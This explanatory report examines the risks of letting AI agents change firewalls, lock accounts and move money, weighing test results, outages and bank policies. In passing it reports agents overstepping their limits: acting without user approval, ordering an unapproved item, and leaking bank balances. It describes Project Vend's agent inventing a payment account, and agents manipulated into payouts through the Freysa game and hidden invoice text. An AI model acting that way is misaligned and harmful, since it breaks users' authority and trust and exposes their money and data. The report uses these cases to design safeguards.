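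Supplying the missing facts is harder. Ding and colleagues' system gives the model a table that links names such as "exam areas" to addresses. Using GPT-4o, an older model, the system correctly interpreted 98.5% of requests for a campus network and 90% for a cloud network before any human correction. The model sometimes assumed that a request about all traffic applied to only one protocol because earlier requests had.

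*NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) tested whether models notice that a new request breaks an existing policy. Suppose a policy blocks a university's dormitories from a service, and a request would allow one computer to use it. A model can't see the conflict unless it knows that the computer is in a dormitory. Of 437 conflicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 172 with only a simple prompt and 19 with tools that looked up group membership, routes and capacity. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed more conflicts with the tools (116) than without them (72), but its false alarms fell from 573 to 83.

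This is encouraging for using agents as reviewers, but Zhang and colleagues used invented requests and expect more misses on real networks. They also say their checks may not cover conflicts that depend on which rule takes precedence, and the contractor's rule is this kind of conflict.

In *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (Taghiyev and Aslanbayli, 2025), a model filled in a structured form, which ordinary software then turned into commands for a Palo Alto firewall. About 85% of the hand-made test cases passed, which required the result to match the expected one exactly. The model could propose rules but not apply them, and a separate program rejected incomplete rules and any rule that allowed traffic from anywhere to anywhere. This limit is sensible, but it would let a complete version of the contractor's rule through, because that rule names one source and a definite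 set of servers. The prototype's simulator wouldn't catch the problem either, since it checks whether commands are well formed, not who can reach what.

*An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (October 2026) tests routing configurations written by free chatbots and leaves access lists and firewalls to later work. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) compares the interfaces through which agents reach a network. Neither study measures how often an agent makes a mistake when it changes the rules of a firewall in use.

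### Two large outages without AI agents

It is fair to compare AI agents with the way organisations change networks now, which also goes wrong. On 22 February 2024 an employee of the American mobile operator AT&T misconfigured a network element, as Randall reported in Broadband Communities. The network then entered a protective mode that disconnected every device. The outage lasted at least 12 hours and blocked more than 92 million calls and more than 25,000 attempts to reach the emergency number 911, according to the regulator's figures in the Benton Institute's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). AT&T reversed the change within two hours, according to Android Authority, but its systems could not cope with so many phones trying to reconnect.

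The regulator, the FCC, found several causes besides the original error. Nobody had reviewed the employee's work, and AT&T had not followed its own procedures or adequately tested the change before or after installation.

Ordinary automation caused the outage at Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for many websites. Every five minutes, a program built a file for telling bots from people and sent it to every machine in the network. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the program began to produce files with duplicate entries. The software on the machines could handle at most 200 entries, and the new version crashed when it received more. Because the change had reached only part of the database, good and bad files alternated at first, and the engineers suspected an attack. Traffic was largely back to normal after about three hours, once they had stopped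 the program and sent out an older file.

The 200-entry limit was a kind of hard limit, and it made matters worse because the software crashed instead of continuing with the last good file. An organisation that sets a hard limit on an agent also has to decide what happens when the agent reaches it.

These two outages are famous because they were so large, and they are not evidence of how often staff or scripts make mistakes. Without knowing how many changes went well, nobody can say whether an agent would have a better record than AT&T's engineers. The outages do show that a single change can disable a national network with no AI agent involved, so checks on changes are worth having whoever makes them. An agent could help by acting as a second reviewer for changes that currently have none.

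### Drafting changes and applying them

The evidence supports using agents to draft changes. Strong models usually turn a clear request into a correct rule, and a bad draft does no harm if a reviewer catches it. But a reviewer who sees only "allow the contractor to reach all servers" is unlikely to notice that the rule could expose the database. The draft should also show the rule's position in the list and examples of traffic the firewall would treat differently. Ordinary software can work these out from the old and new rule lists, so the reviewer does not have to rely on the agent's description.

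The case for letting agents apply changes is much weaker. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) argues that operators should separate drafting a change from the authority to commit it, and the test results support this for a company's main firewall and routers. Even at a failure rate far below NetConfArena's 14.8%, failures would add up over many changes. Automatic rollback can restore a connection that a change has cut, but it will not react if a change exposes a database. An agent can reasonably apply changes by itself in an emulated copy of the network, where mistakes do little harm and independent tests can check the result before an engineer makes the same change on the real network.

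An agent could plausibly be allowed to block a single address temporarily on a live firewall without an engineer's approval. The organisation can fix the rule's position, form and duration in advance, so the agent chooses only the address. It may choose the wrong one and cut off a customer, but the customer will probably complain and the block will expire. Rules that allow traffic should wait for an engineer's approval, because a mistake in one can go unnoticed until an intruder finds it.

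## Agents that lock devices and accounts

Blocking an address at the firewall mostly affects outsiders, but containment cuts off the organisation's own devices and accounts, so a mistake can leave an accountant without email on the day salaries are due. Some organisations accept this risk to respond faster.

### How automatic containment works

Microsoft sells one such system, automatic attack disruption, as part of its Defender security software. According to Microsoft's documentation, it combines graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models. It picks from a short list of responses instead of planning a series of steps, so it isn't quite an AI agent. But it acts alone within limits, and an AI agent with that authority would face the same difficulties.

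Defender collects signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications, and groups those that seem to belong to one attack into a single incident. A strange login, an unfamiliar program and a new email-forwarding rule might each be harmless, but all three involving one employee within an hour look like a break-in. Defender then identifies which devices and accounts the attacker is using. If its confidence is high enough, it acts on them without human approval.

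| Response | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain device | Other computers that run Defender refuse traffic to and from the device |
| Isolate device | The device cuts its own network connections, except those that security staff need |
| Contain user | Computers that run Defender restrict the account, which stays open in the company's directory |
| Disable user | The directory suspends the account, so it stops working wherever staff log in through the directory |

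Microsoft states a confidence of 99% or higher for these responses. Confidence here means precision, the share of the system's positive decisions that are correct, so about one containment in a hundred may hit a device or account that no attacker was using. Microsoft bases the figure on production data and runs new detectors in an audit mode before letting them trigger a response.

Microsoft published a timeline of an attack on the direct-selling company QNET. A user opened a malicious file, and two detectors later raised alerts within the same second. Over the next 102 seconds, Defender combined the alerts and chose to isolate the device, because the malicious code was already running there and showed no sign of spreading. Isolating it took another 26 seconds. The total of 128 seconds doesn't include the time before the first alert, and according to the timeline the user opened the file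 at some point in the preceding hour.

An analyst can undo all of this in the Defender portal by clicking on the device to release it or on the account to enable it again, as Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains. Device isolation, which Microsoft introduced as a preview in May 2026, also ends automatically after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*.

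Defender isolates only workstations in this way. On a domain controller, the server that checks everyone's logins, it blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic and leaves essential functions running. According to trackr.live's technical blog post *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, the reasoning is that cutting such a server off would do more harm than letting the attack run a little longer.

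A company can also exclude particular users, devices and addresses from automatic containment, or switch it off for a whole group of devices. Microsoft advises doing this only for a few devices, since excluded devices have less protection. The trackr.live post suggests that the business, not the security team, should choose the exclusions, such as a tablet in an operating theatre or a workstation on a trading floor. It also passes on a warning that a laptop which sends all its traffic through the company's private network may lose contact with Defender's servers once isolated. A company should therefore test that it can release an isolated device before it relies on doing so.

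Even a correct lockout can confuse the people it protects. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee typed a password into a fake website. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise that Defender had done this, mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack, and called in the security leadership.

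### How little time there is, by the vendor's account

People usually argue for automatic containment by pointing to ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. Microsoft's *Disrupting Attacks in Real Time* reports that attackers start moving towards other machines 72 minutes after a user clicks a malicious link. In a 2023 case, Defender blocked a ransomware group about half an hour into its attack. In another case, at a medical research laboratory, Microsoft says the first sign of the attack came at about 4 a.m. on a Friday.

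These figures and the 99% come from Microsoft, which sells the product and chose which cases to publish. It has not released false-positive rates across its customers, as trackr.live points out. The cases show that the software can act in about two minutes, but not how often it acts wrongly.

The figures also support automation during office hours less strongly than they seem to. If attackers typically need an hour, an analyst who answers alerts within ten minutes can isolate a laptop by hand. The case for automation is much stronger at night, and for companies with nobody on duty then. An organisation could reasonably let the software act alone at night and only propose lockouts during the day.

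### Why 99% is hard to reach

High precision is much harder to reach than it sounds because attacks are rare compared with the harmless events that resemble them. Suppose one event in 10,000 is part of an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attack events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million events, it would catch 95 of the 100 attack events and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be right.

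In general, if *p* is the share of events that are attacks, *s* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless events it wrongly flags, then

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *s*. The table shows this for a million events that include 100 attacks.

| Attacks the detector catches | Harmless events it flags | Right alarms | False alarms | Precision |
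|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 95% | 1 in a million | 95 | 1 | 99% |

Catching every attack barely raises the share of alarms that are real attacks. For that share to reach 99%, the false alarm rate has to fall by a factor of a thousand, to about one in a million.

This is why Defender combines signals before it acts. Suppose two detectors each flag one harmless event in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will flag about one harmless event in a million, so a system that acts only when both flag an event reaches about 99% precision, though it catches only about 90% of attacks, compared with 95% for one detector.

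The assumption that the detectors' mistakes are unrelated is weak. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposal for governing automated cyber defence, describes a hypothetical system that sees a critical server renaming files in bulk, mistakes this for ransomware, and cuts the server off. The company is actually moving its data on schedule, and the isolation disrupts a service that customers use. A migration like this could set off several detectors at once, so adding more of them would not help much. A record of planned changes would help. Kang and colleagues suggest that the system should propose lockouts rather than carry them out during migrations and maintenance, or whenever its information about planned changes is missing or out of date.

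Precision also depends on how common attacks are where the detector runs. At a company where attacks are ten times rarer, the detector in the last row of the table would be right only about nine times in ten when it flags an attack. Microsoft's 99% may well be accurate across all its customers but too high for some of them.

### Two agents that sort and raise alerts

Employees who report suspicious emails screen out many harmless ones before the detector sees them. In a random sample of reports from Microsoft staff, about 12% were malicious, and at that rate the detector that was right 9% of the time would be right 99% of the time. This makes reviewing these reports a suitable task for an agent, and one such agent has been tested in a randomised trial.

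Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts reported emails into malicious and harmless and explains each verdict. Bono works at Microsoft. The trial's 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails, and Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- 52 analysts worked without the agent, on emails in random order.
- 59 saw the emails the agent had judged malicious first, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.
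- 56 saw the same order together with the agent's verdicts and explanations.

Bono drew the emails from a set of 93, 11 of them malicious, that the agent had judged without a mistake. To see how analysts would handle the agent's mistakes, Bono gave some emails a false verdict with a plausible explanation. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious.

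The product closes emails that the agent judges harmless, so analysts normally read only the rest. Bono calculated that analysts working this way would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without the agent. The factor was 3.1 when a fifth of all emails were malicious, the agent caught 80% of those, and 80% of the emails it flagged were malicious. More than four-fifths of the gain came from not reading the emails the agent had closed.

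The trial also measured how well people did the same task alone, which is rare. Analysts without the agent caught 79% of malicious emails, but Bono estimates that only 42% of the emails they called malicious actually were. An agent that is right 80% of the time does better on that second measure.

Analysts often failed to correct the agent's mistakes. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict also missed the threat, compared with 17% of those working without the agent. When it wrongly flagged a harmless email as malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw the verdict also judged it malicious, compared with 48% of those working without the agent. Bono takes this small, statistically insignificant difference as evidence that analysts do not simply approve the agent's accusations. That seems right, but analysts who saw a false accusation still caught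 it less than half the time. These rates come from only a few altered emails, five of them wrongly flagged, and Bono wrote the explanations to be believable, so an agent's natural mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

When an agent wrongly closes an email, nobody sees the mistake. Bono argues that having analysts reread the closed emails would catch few of these mistakes, because analysts tend to agree with the agent. If so, the agent's miss rate limits how well the organisation is protected, and the organisation should measure that rate by giving a sample of closed emails to analysts who can't see the agent's verdict.

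*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes a second Microsoft agent, which has the harder job of finding parts of an attack that other detectors missed. It starts from an incident that Defender has already found, plans questions, and searches the records for evidence that something was or wasn't missed. It raises an alert if it finds something new, which happened in about 15% of the incidents it investigated.

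Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of these alerts. They judged 871 right and 217 wrong, a precision of 80.1%. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for the first stage of an attack, when there is little evidence and a harmless login can look suspicious. Freitas and Gharib traced most errors to ambiguous records, administrators' ordinary work that resembled an attack, and unclear feedback from customers. The customers chose which alerts to grade, so the true precision could be somewhat higher or lower.

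The grades apply to an agent running GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. In a laboratory test with GPT-5.4, 97% of the agent's alerts were right. But Freitas and Gharib tested it on ten complex incidents, such as ransomware attacks, and checked whether it could find stages whose alerts they had removed. A suspicious event in the records of a real attack is much more likely to be part of an attack than one on an ordinary day, so the 97% doesn't apply to ordinary days. The 9% detector looks excellent on reported emails for the same reason.

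### Why 80% can serve for alerts and not for lockouts

Suppose an analyst takes 15 minutes to read and dismiss a wrong alert. At 80% precision, 200 of every 1,000 alerts are wrong, so the team spends 50 hours on them. It also learns of 800 pieces of malicious activity, most of which its other tools had missed. Many security teams would accept that tradeoff, though one that already ignores half its alerts might not.

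If the same 1,000 decisions were lockouts and 80% were correct, 200 devices or people would lose access when there was no attack. If 99% were correct, ten would. Administrators would be wrongly locked out more often than other staff, because their work is one of the things the agent misreads. They are also the people who repair wrong lockouts.

The alerts recommend remedies, such as isolating a machine or resetting a password. An analyst can carry these out, so the agent only proposes them. Letting the agent carry them out would save less time than one might expect, because it takes a median of 28 minutes per incident, nearly as long as the ransomware group in Microsoft's example had before Defender stopped it.

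The precision an agent needs before it locks a device or account depends on how much harm a wrong lockout would do compared with a missed attack. Isolating one workstation for an hour does little harm compared with letting ransomware spread from it, so a precision well below 99% might be good enough there, whereas 99.9% could be too low for locking a hospital's login server. Kang and colleagues set limits according to how much of an organisation an action affects. Their example policy for a company lets the system isolate single machines outside production without approval, requires two people's approval for production accounts and services that customers use, and forbids it to revoke credentials across the whole organisation. They based this policy on imagined failures, including a mass lockout, rather than on measurements of real ones.

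### When an attacker wants the lockout

Precision figures reflect normal conditions, which attackers can change. In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a research paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Enriquez (2026) found that attackers could use an organisation's automatic lockouts against it.

Microsoft did not comment on the paper, according to CSO Online. Microsoft advises keeping automatic attack disruption on, setting the level of automation separately for each group of devices, and excluding particular users, devices or addresses when there is a reason to. It warns that turning the whole feature off materially increases risk. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, also considers such tools important, especially for short-staffed security teams, but wants organisations to tune and test them as they would any other automation.

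The two positions are compatible. A company can leave containment on for ordinary laptops and accounts, cap how many accounts the agent may disable in an hour, and exclude a few emergency administrator accounts so that somebody can always get back in. Those excluded accounts need closer monitoring because attackers would most want them.

### Unlocking accounts and granting access

Many help-desk systems let the same staff lock accounts and reset passwords, but an agent's wrong lockouts are easier to catch than its wrong resets. An employee who is wrongly locked out calls the help desk within minutes. If an agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor has every reason to keep quiet, and the real owner may notice nothing until her own password fails.

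In a large incident in 2026, an AI support assistant at Meta, which owns Instagram, emailed password reset links to strangers. Meta had given the assistant the job of helping people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, explains that the system did not properly check whether the email address a person supplied matched the one on the account. Strangers could then set a new password and log in to accounts without two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone.

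*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot* (Whittaker, 2026) reports from a filing in Maine that Meta notified 20,225 people. The number of thefts is probably a little lower, since Meta said in a letter that its figure for Nebraska was an upper bound and that some of the people who used the tool there may have been the real owners. According to Gizmodo's account of the Maine filing, the breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, more than six weeks later. By then the method was spreading on the messaging service Telegram, and hackers had defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force (Krebs on Security, 2026). Meta had not found the fault through the thousands of less conspicuous thefts.

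It is debatable whether the AI was at fault. Meta wrote that the support tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code. If so, a human support worker using the same system could have sent the same links. But a worker might have wondered why so many people wanted their links sent to new addresses, and could not have handled so many requests alone. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, thinks chatbots can be persuaded and tricked just as human support staff can. In either case, the system that sends the links lacked a rule to refuse every address not already on the account. With that rule, it would not have mattered what anyone persuaded the assistant to request.

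Accuracy is a poor measure of agents that grant access. If one reset request in 1,000 comes from a thief, an agent that approves every request is right 99.9% of the time but lets in every thief. A more useful measure is the share of fraudulent requests that the agent refuses, which an organisation can find only by sending it fraudulent requests of its own. Complaints won't reveal this share, as Meta's six weeks suggest. The same applies to agents that approve requests for access to files or systems.

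Unlocking an account after a containment also grants access. Microsoft warns that existing scripts that check whether every current employee has an active account could switch an account back on while an attacker is still using it. A help-desk agent trying to help a locked-out caller could do the same. An organisation that lets software lock accounts without human approval should therefore have a person unlock them, at least while the incident is open.

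In ordinary resets, an agent can still find the account, explain the steps and ask the system to send a link to the address or phone number already on file. It should not be able to change that address or number, because anyone who persuaded it to do so could then receive the link.

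## Agents with access to bank accounts and payments

Meta's support assistant let strangers into people's accounts. In October 2026, large American banks described a different problem, in which account holders had given agents access themselves.

### What the banks found in October 2026

The news site Axios reported that banks had detected outside AI agents at work in customers' online accounts. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Axios reporter Madison Mills explained that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, which breaks the banks' terms but involves no hacking. Mills also described signs that some agents had acted without their users' approval. In one example, an agent called a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder.

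How often agents went that far is unknown. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Axios gave no number of affected accounts. Gulf News found no confirmed report of a customer losing money. A banking source told Reuters that activity isn't automatically unauthorised if the account holder shared the login willingly. The October reports are therefore good evidence that people will give an agent their banking password, but weak evidence of what agents then do with it.

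Several banks had announced restrictions on AI agents before Axios published. They seem to have been responding to Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September and that can act for its user. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) lists announcements by JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab, and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) adds Bank of America's.

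| Bank | Position on outside agents | What the bank allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase (13 October) | Blocks agents that log in as the customer; chief executive Jamie Dimon cited "rogue agents" | Read-only data through services such as Plaid; no transfers or bill payments |
| Bank of America (14 October) | Limits access to deposits until it has settled who is liable for an agent's payments | Wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
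| Citigroup (16 October) | Does not let agents log in or make transactions | Limited read-only data through approved providers |
| Charles Schwab (16 October) | Blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week to move clients' money | Is building connections for balances and research, without transfers |

Morgan Stanley also began blocking outside agents, though a spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Wells Fargo rewrote its terms instead of blocking outside agents.

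Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, takes the company's count as a sign that people aren't ready to trust AI with their full accounts, according to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*. But the count is hard to interpret because it includes only the attempts Schwab recognised, and an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer. The bank may still spot the agent from its behaviour after login, and Reuters' source said banks usually do. The login codes that many banks also require are little help if the agent can read the customer's email or text messages.

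### The case for letting agents in

Banks' security worries about agents may be sound, but banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. The average American checking account pays about 0.1% interest, and Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could move household cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The real cost would probably be much lower, because many customers would never set up an agent.

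David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks most of the activity that Axios described came from customers who had shared their logins, which may break a bank's terms but is not a cyberattack. In a post quoted by Blaze Media (2026), he wrote that banks should therefore support agents that act at a customer's direction. His example was American Express, whose approved connection in Muse lets users easily grant, limit and revoke access. He called read-only access a sensible interim step and urged caution about agents that can move money with a customer's own login.

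Sacks and the banks disagree less than the headlines suggested. JPMorgan and Citigroup already allow read-only access through approved services, and Schwab is building it. The remaining disagreement between Sacks and the banks is over whether this is a step toward broader access.

Requiring an agent to get approval before transferring money costs a household little. Suppose a customer has $8,000 in an account that pays 0.1%, and her agent finds one that pays 3.3%. Moving the money would earn her an extra $256 a year. If the agent can only propose the transfer and she takes a week to approve it, she loses about $5. In this case, letting the agent move the money without asking would save her only that $5 and the minute it takes to approve. A one-in-1,600 chance that the agent would lose the whole $8,000 would cancel the $5 saving.

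A company with $10 million idle, however, would forgo nearly $900 a day at the same rates. But banks have long sold companies automatic sweeps, which follow a fixed rule and move money only between the company's own accounts. An agent would have to do better than that rule to be worth the extra risk.

### Mistakes by personal agents

An agent with read-only access to a bank account can still make harmful mistakes. Shane Mac, the chief executive of a startup, gave an agent called Grok Bot read-only access to his accounts, and it posted his balances to a company chat. Mint, which carried the Wall Street Journal's article on the case, reports that Mac had a second agent for work and thought he had kept the two separate. The agent had confused chat groups with similar names. The read-only limit prevented the agent from moving money, but nothing restricted where it could send what it had read.

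One Meta employee, who said he had never discussed banking with Muse, received a message from it about fishing weather that ended with a Capital One balance of $2,722.58 and a Schwab balance of $5,899.57. According to *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on more than two dozen internal posts, Meta described such cases as isolated incidents and said many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, meaning text that the model had made up. An invented balance would not expose anyone's private information, but it could mislead a user who relies on it to decide whether a bill will clear.

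Another Meta employee found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. These notifications often include login codes sent by text message, so a user could unknowingly give an agent the means to pass a bank's second check.

Annica Benning's agent, made by a startup called Instinct, sensibly required her to approve purchases through a link. After returning a swimsuit, she asked the agent for alternatives from the same site. It sent her a link for a bikini, and although she says she never approved it, she received an email confirming the order, which she could not cancel. Her explanation is that the approval step applied only to credit cards and the agent had paid with store credit.

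If she is right, the designers required approval for one payment method rather than for purchases in general. A company could easily make the same mistake by requiring a manager's approval for bank transfers but not for refunds, gift cards or credit notes.

Benning's agent also booked a restaurant for an evening when she had other plans, even though it had information about those plans. The booking carried a no-show fee of $50 a head, which the restaurant agreed to waive. A spending limit would not have caught this, because the agent spent nothing when it accepted a condition that could cost money later. An invoice agent might do the same by agreeing to a supplier's new terms in an email.

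Mac's agent mixed up two chats with similar names, and another user's agent merged two children with the same first name on a birthday guest list. Companies have suppliers with similar names too, so a payments agent should pick payees by an account number that someone has already checked, not by name.

Journalists chose these cases because they are odd, so the cases show what kinds of mistakes agents make but not how often. Benning estimates, without having measured it, that her agent works perfectly 90% of the time. An agent with that record would mishandle one invoice in ten, which few companies would accept from a clerk.

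### Tests of agents that handle money

Controlled tests are better suited to measuring error rates, though the best-known ones used models from 2025 or earlier. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, built a simulated vending-machine business in which an agent orders stock and sets prices. In early results, the best models outperformed a person in some runs and ruined the business in others, with the same set-up each time. One business collapsed because the agent misread the timing of a delivery. A company that connects an agent to its bank account gets only one run, so the worst results in a test like this matter more than the average.

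Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried a real shop in Anthropic's office, in an experiment called Project Vend. In the first phase, in 2025, a Claude model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. It lost money. It sold some goods below cost, gave discounts to customers who argued for them, and for a time told people to pay into an account it had made up. By the second phase, late that year, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures had mostly stopped the losses, but staff could still talk the agent into bad deals. Most of the customers were Anthropic employees having fun with it, and a supplier who stood to gain would presumably try harder.

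In a 2024 game called Freysa, an AI agent controlled a pot of money and had instructions not to transfer it. Players paid for each message they sent to the agent, and whoever persuaded it to pay out could keep the pot. One player succeeded when it held about $47,000. Models are harder to trick now, but the ban on transfers should have been a hard limit rather than an instruction to the model.

Some research on companies' cash management is more encouraging. Aldasoro and Desai, in work for the Bank for International Settlements, concluded that agents could viably take over a significant part of routine cash management, but noted that authorities may need to consider safeguards. GLEIF, the foundation that runs an international system of identity codes for companies, cites their research in *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026).

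None of this measures the work most companies have in mind, which is matching invoices to orders and paying known suppliers on time. A company can measure that itself by having the agent propose payments for a few months while staff pay as before without seeing the proposals. It then examines every case where the agent's proposals differ from what staff paid.

### Proving what the customer asked for

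When an AI agent buys something online, the shop can't assume that the customer wanted it, as it could if a person had typed in the card details. If the customer later disputes the purchase, the shop needs evidence of what she asked the agent to buy. Google, Mastercard and Visa have built schemes to supply some of that evidence.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. It requires two mandates for each purchase. A mandate is a digital record with a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature stops matching if anyone later alters the record.

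| Mandate | What it records | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | The items and terms that the customer accepts | The merchant |
| Payment mandate | Permission to pay for that particular checkout | The company that holds the customer's payment details, the payment network and the merchant's payment processor |

Suppose a customer asks an agent for running shoes and is there to approve the purchase. Putting together AP2's own pages and a description by Eco, a payments company, the purchase goes like this:

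1. The merchant prepares a checkout, which lists the shoes and the price, and signs it.
2. The agent fills in both mandates. The checkout mandate includes a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, as AP2's *Checkout Mandate* specifies. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text, and it changes if anyone changes the text.
3. A "trusted surface" displays the purchase to the customer and collects her signature. This is a screen that ordinary software controls, not the agent.
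4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds her payment details. If the mandate passes the checks, the agent receives a credential for the payment.
5. The agent passes this credential and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant confirms that the customer signed the same checkout that it created, and then has its processor take the payment.

Both sides get receipts they can use in a dispute. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for online shops, the signature on the checkout mandate also covers the merchant's signature, so neither side can later claim a different price.

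The trusted surface is the most important part of the design. If the agent described the purchase in its own words, a mistaken or manipulated agent could show the customer one thing and buy another. The checkout mandate would also have helped Benning, because it applies to the purchase and not the means of payment. A shop that required her signature for every checkout would have refused the bikini order, even if it was paid for with store credit.

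The scheme gives weaker proof of the customer's wishes when she isn't present at checkout. In that case, she signs an "open" mandate in advance, which sets out her goals and constraints, and the agent later produces a "closed" mandate for a particular checkout. The strength of the proof depends on how much of what she wants the software can check. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, for example, links the credential issuer to the user and the user to the agent, and each link limits the next. According to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, software checks the amount, payee and merchant when the payment goes through, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information.

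A customer who wants blue shoes in size 42 for under $100 could therefore receive red ones in size 38 for $95, and the payment would go through. She would have a record of her request, which should help her get a refund. The Paypers reports that in such cases Verifiable Intent gives the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation. However, a merchant who wants the sale has little reason to ask.

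Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, deals more with the agent's identity. The agent signs its requests to a shop's website so that the shop can tell a recognised agent from an unknown bot. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm Goodwin, Visa also requires companies that provide such agents to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. GLEIF reports that agents have been making live purchases through Visa's system since December 2025.

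All three schemes were designed for shopping. A company that wants an agent to pay suppliers by bank transfer needs something similar. GLEIF proposes a credential that would let an agent prove which company it represents and what the company has allowed it to do, but its use for supplier payments is still only a pilot concept. The schemes also don't verify that customers understand what they sign. A customer who signs "book me a holiday under $3,000" has validly authorized a very wide range of holidays.

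### Who bears a loss in the United States

How American law treats an agent's payment depends on how the agent paid. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers transfers from a consumer's bank account. According to Goodwin, if a consumer gives a person or an AI agent her login to make payments, the law presumes that she authorised those payments, even the ones that went beyond what she intended.

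Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a $120 electricity bill and the agent sends $1,200. The bank generally owes her nothing unless she had already told it that the agent no longer had her permission, or it had breached its own security procedures. Otherwise, she has to ask the electricity company for the difference. Deleting the agent from her phone is not enough to make the bank liable, because that does not notify the bank.

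Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z. A purchase counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the cardholder can dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and if she succeeds, the merchant usually loses the money. Goodwin expects some customers to dispute purchases on these grounds when they simply dislike what an agent chose. For shopping, a consumer is therefore safer giving an agent a card than a bank login.

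Companies have the least protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form, governs commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. If a company and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the company even if nobody there authorised it. If hidden text in an invoice leads an agent to pay a fraudster, the agent's token will have passed every agreed check, so the company normally bears the loss.

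### The banks' new terms

Banks have started to spell out the customer's responsibility in their contracts. Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms have treated every transaction that a customer's agent starts as one the customer authorised, and the bank disclaims any duty to monitor agents. JPMorgan's terms will have much the same result from 1 January 2027. Citigroup changed its terms in November, and TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that the customer is responsible even if someone hacks the agent. Citigroup's own AI tools are an exception. PNC prohibits agents from making transactions without its specific permission.

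These terms may not always hold. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* notes that existing consumer protections may still affect disputes over unauthorised transfers. Consumers cannot waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a bank cannot make a payment authorised just by calling it authorised in a contract.

Lawyers also disagree about the law. Goodwin regards how liability is split between customers and banks as largely settled, while Lande (2026), writing for an American law firm, warned that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under Regulation E. The hardest case is probably one in which a criminal takes control of the agent. The customer gave her login to the agent, not to the criminal, and a court might well think that matters.

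Some financial companies support the use of AI agents but leave the risk with the customer. The broker Robinhood gives agents separate accounts with their own limits and an off switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Customers bear any losses in these accounts, but the agent can't reach money they keep elsewhere.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

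British and European rules require payment providers to apply strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two of three kinds of independent proof: something the customer knows, something she has, and something she is, such as a fingerprint. An agent can't supply these in the ordinary way. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), from the law firm Freshfields, suggests that the customer could pass the check once and the provider could then issue a token, limited in time and scope, as evidence that she had. The current rules don't explicitly provide for this, so firms may need to consult their regulators.

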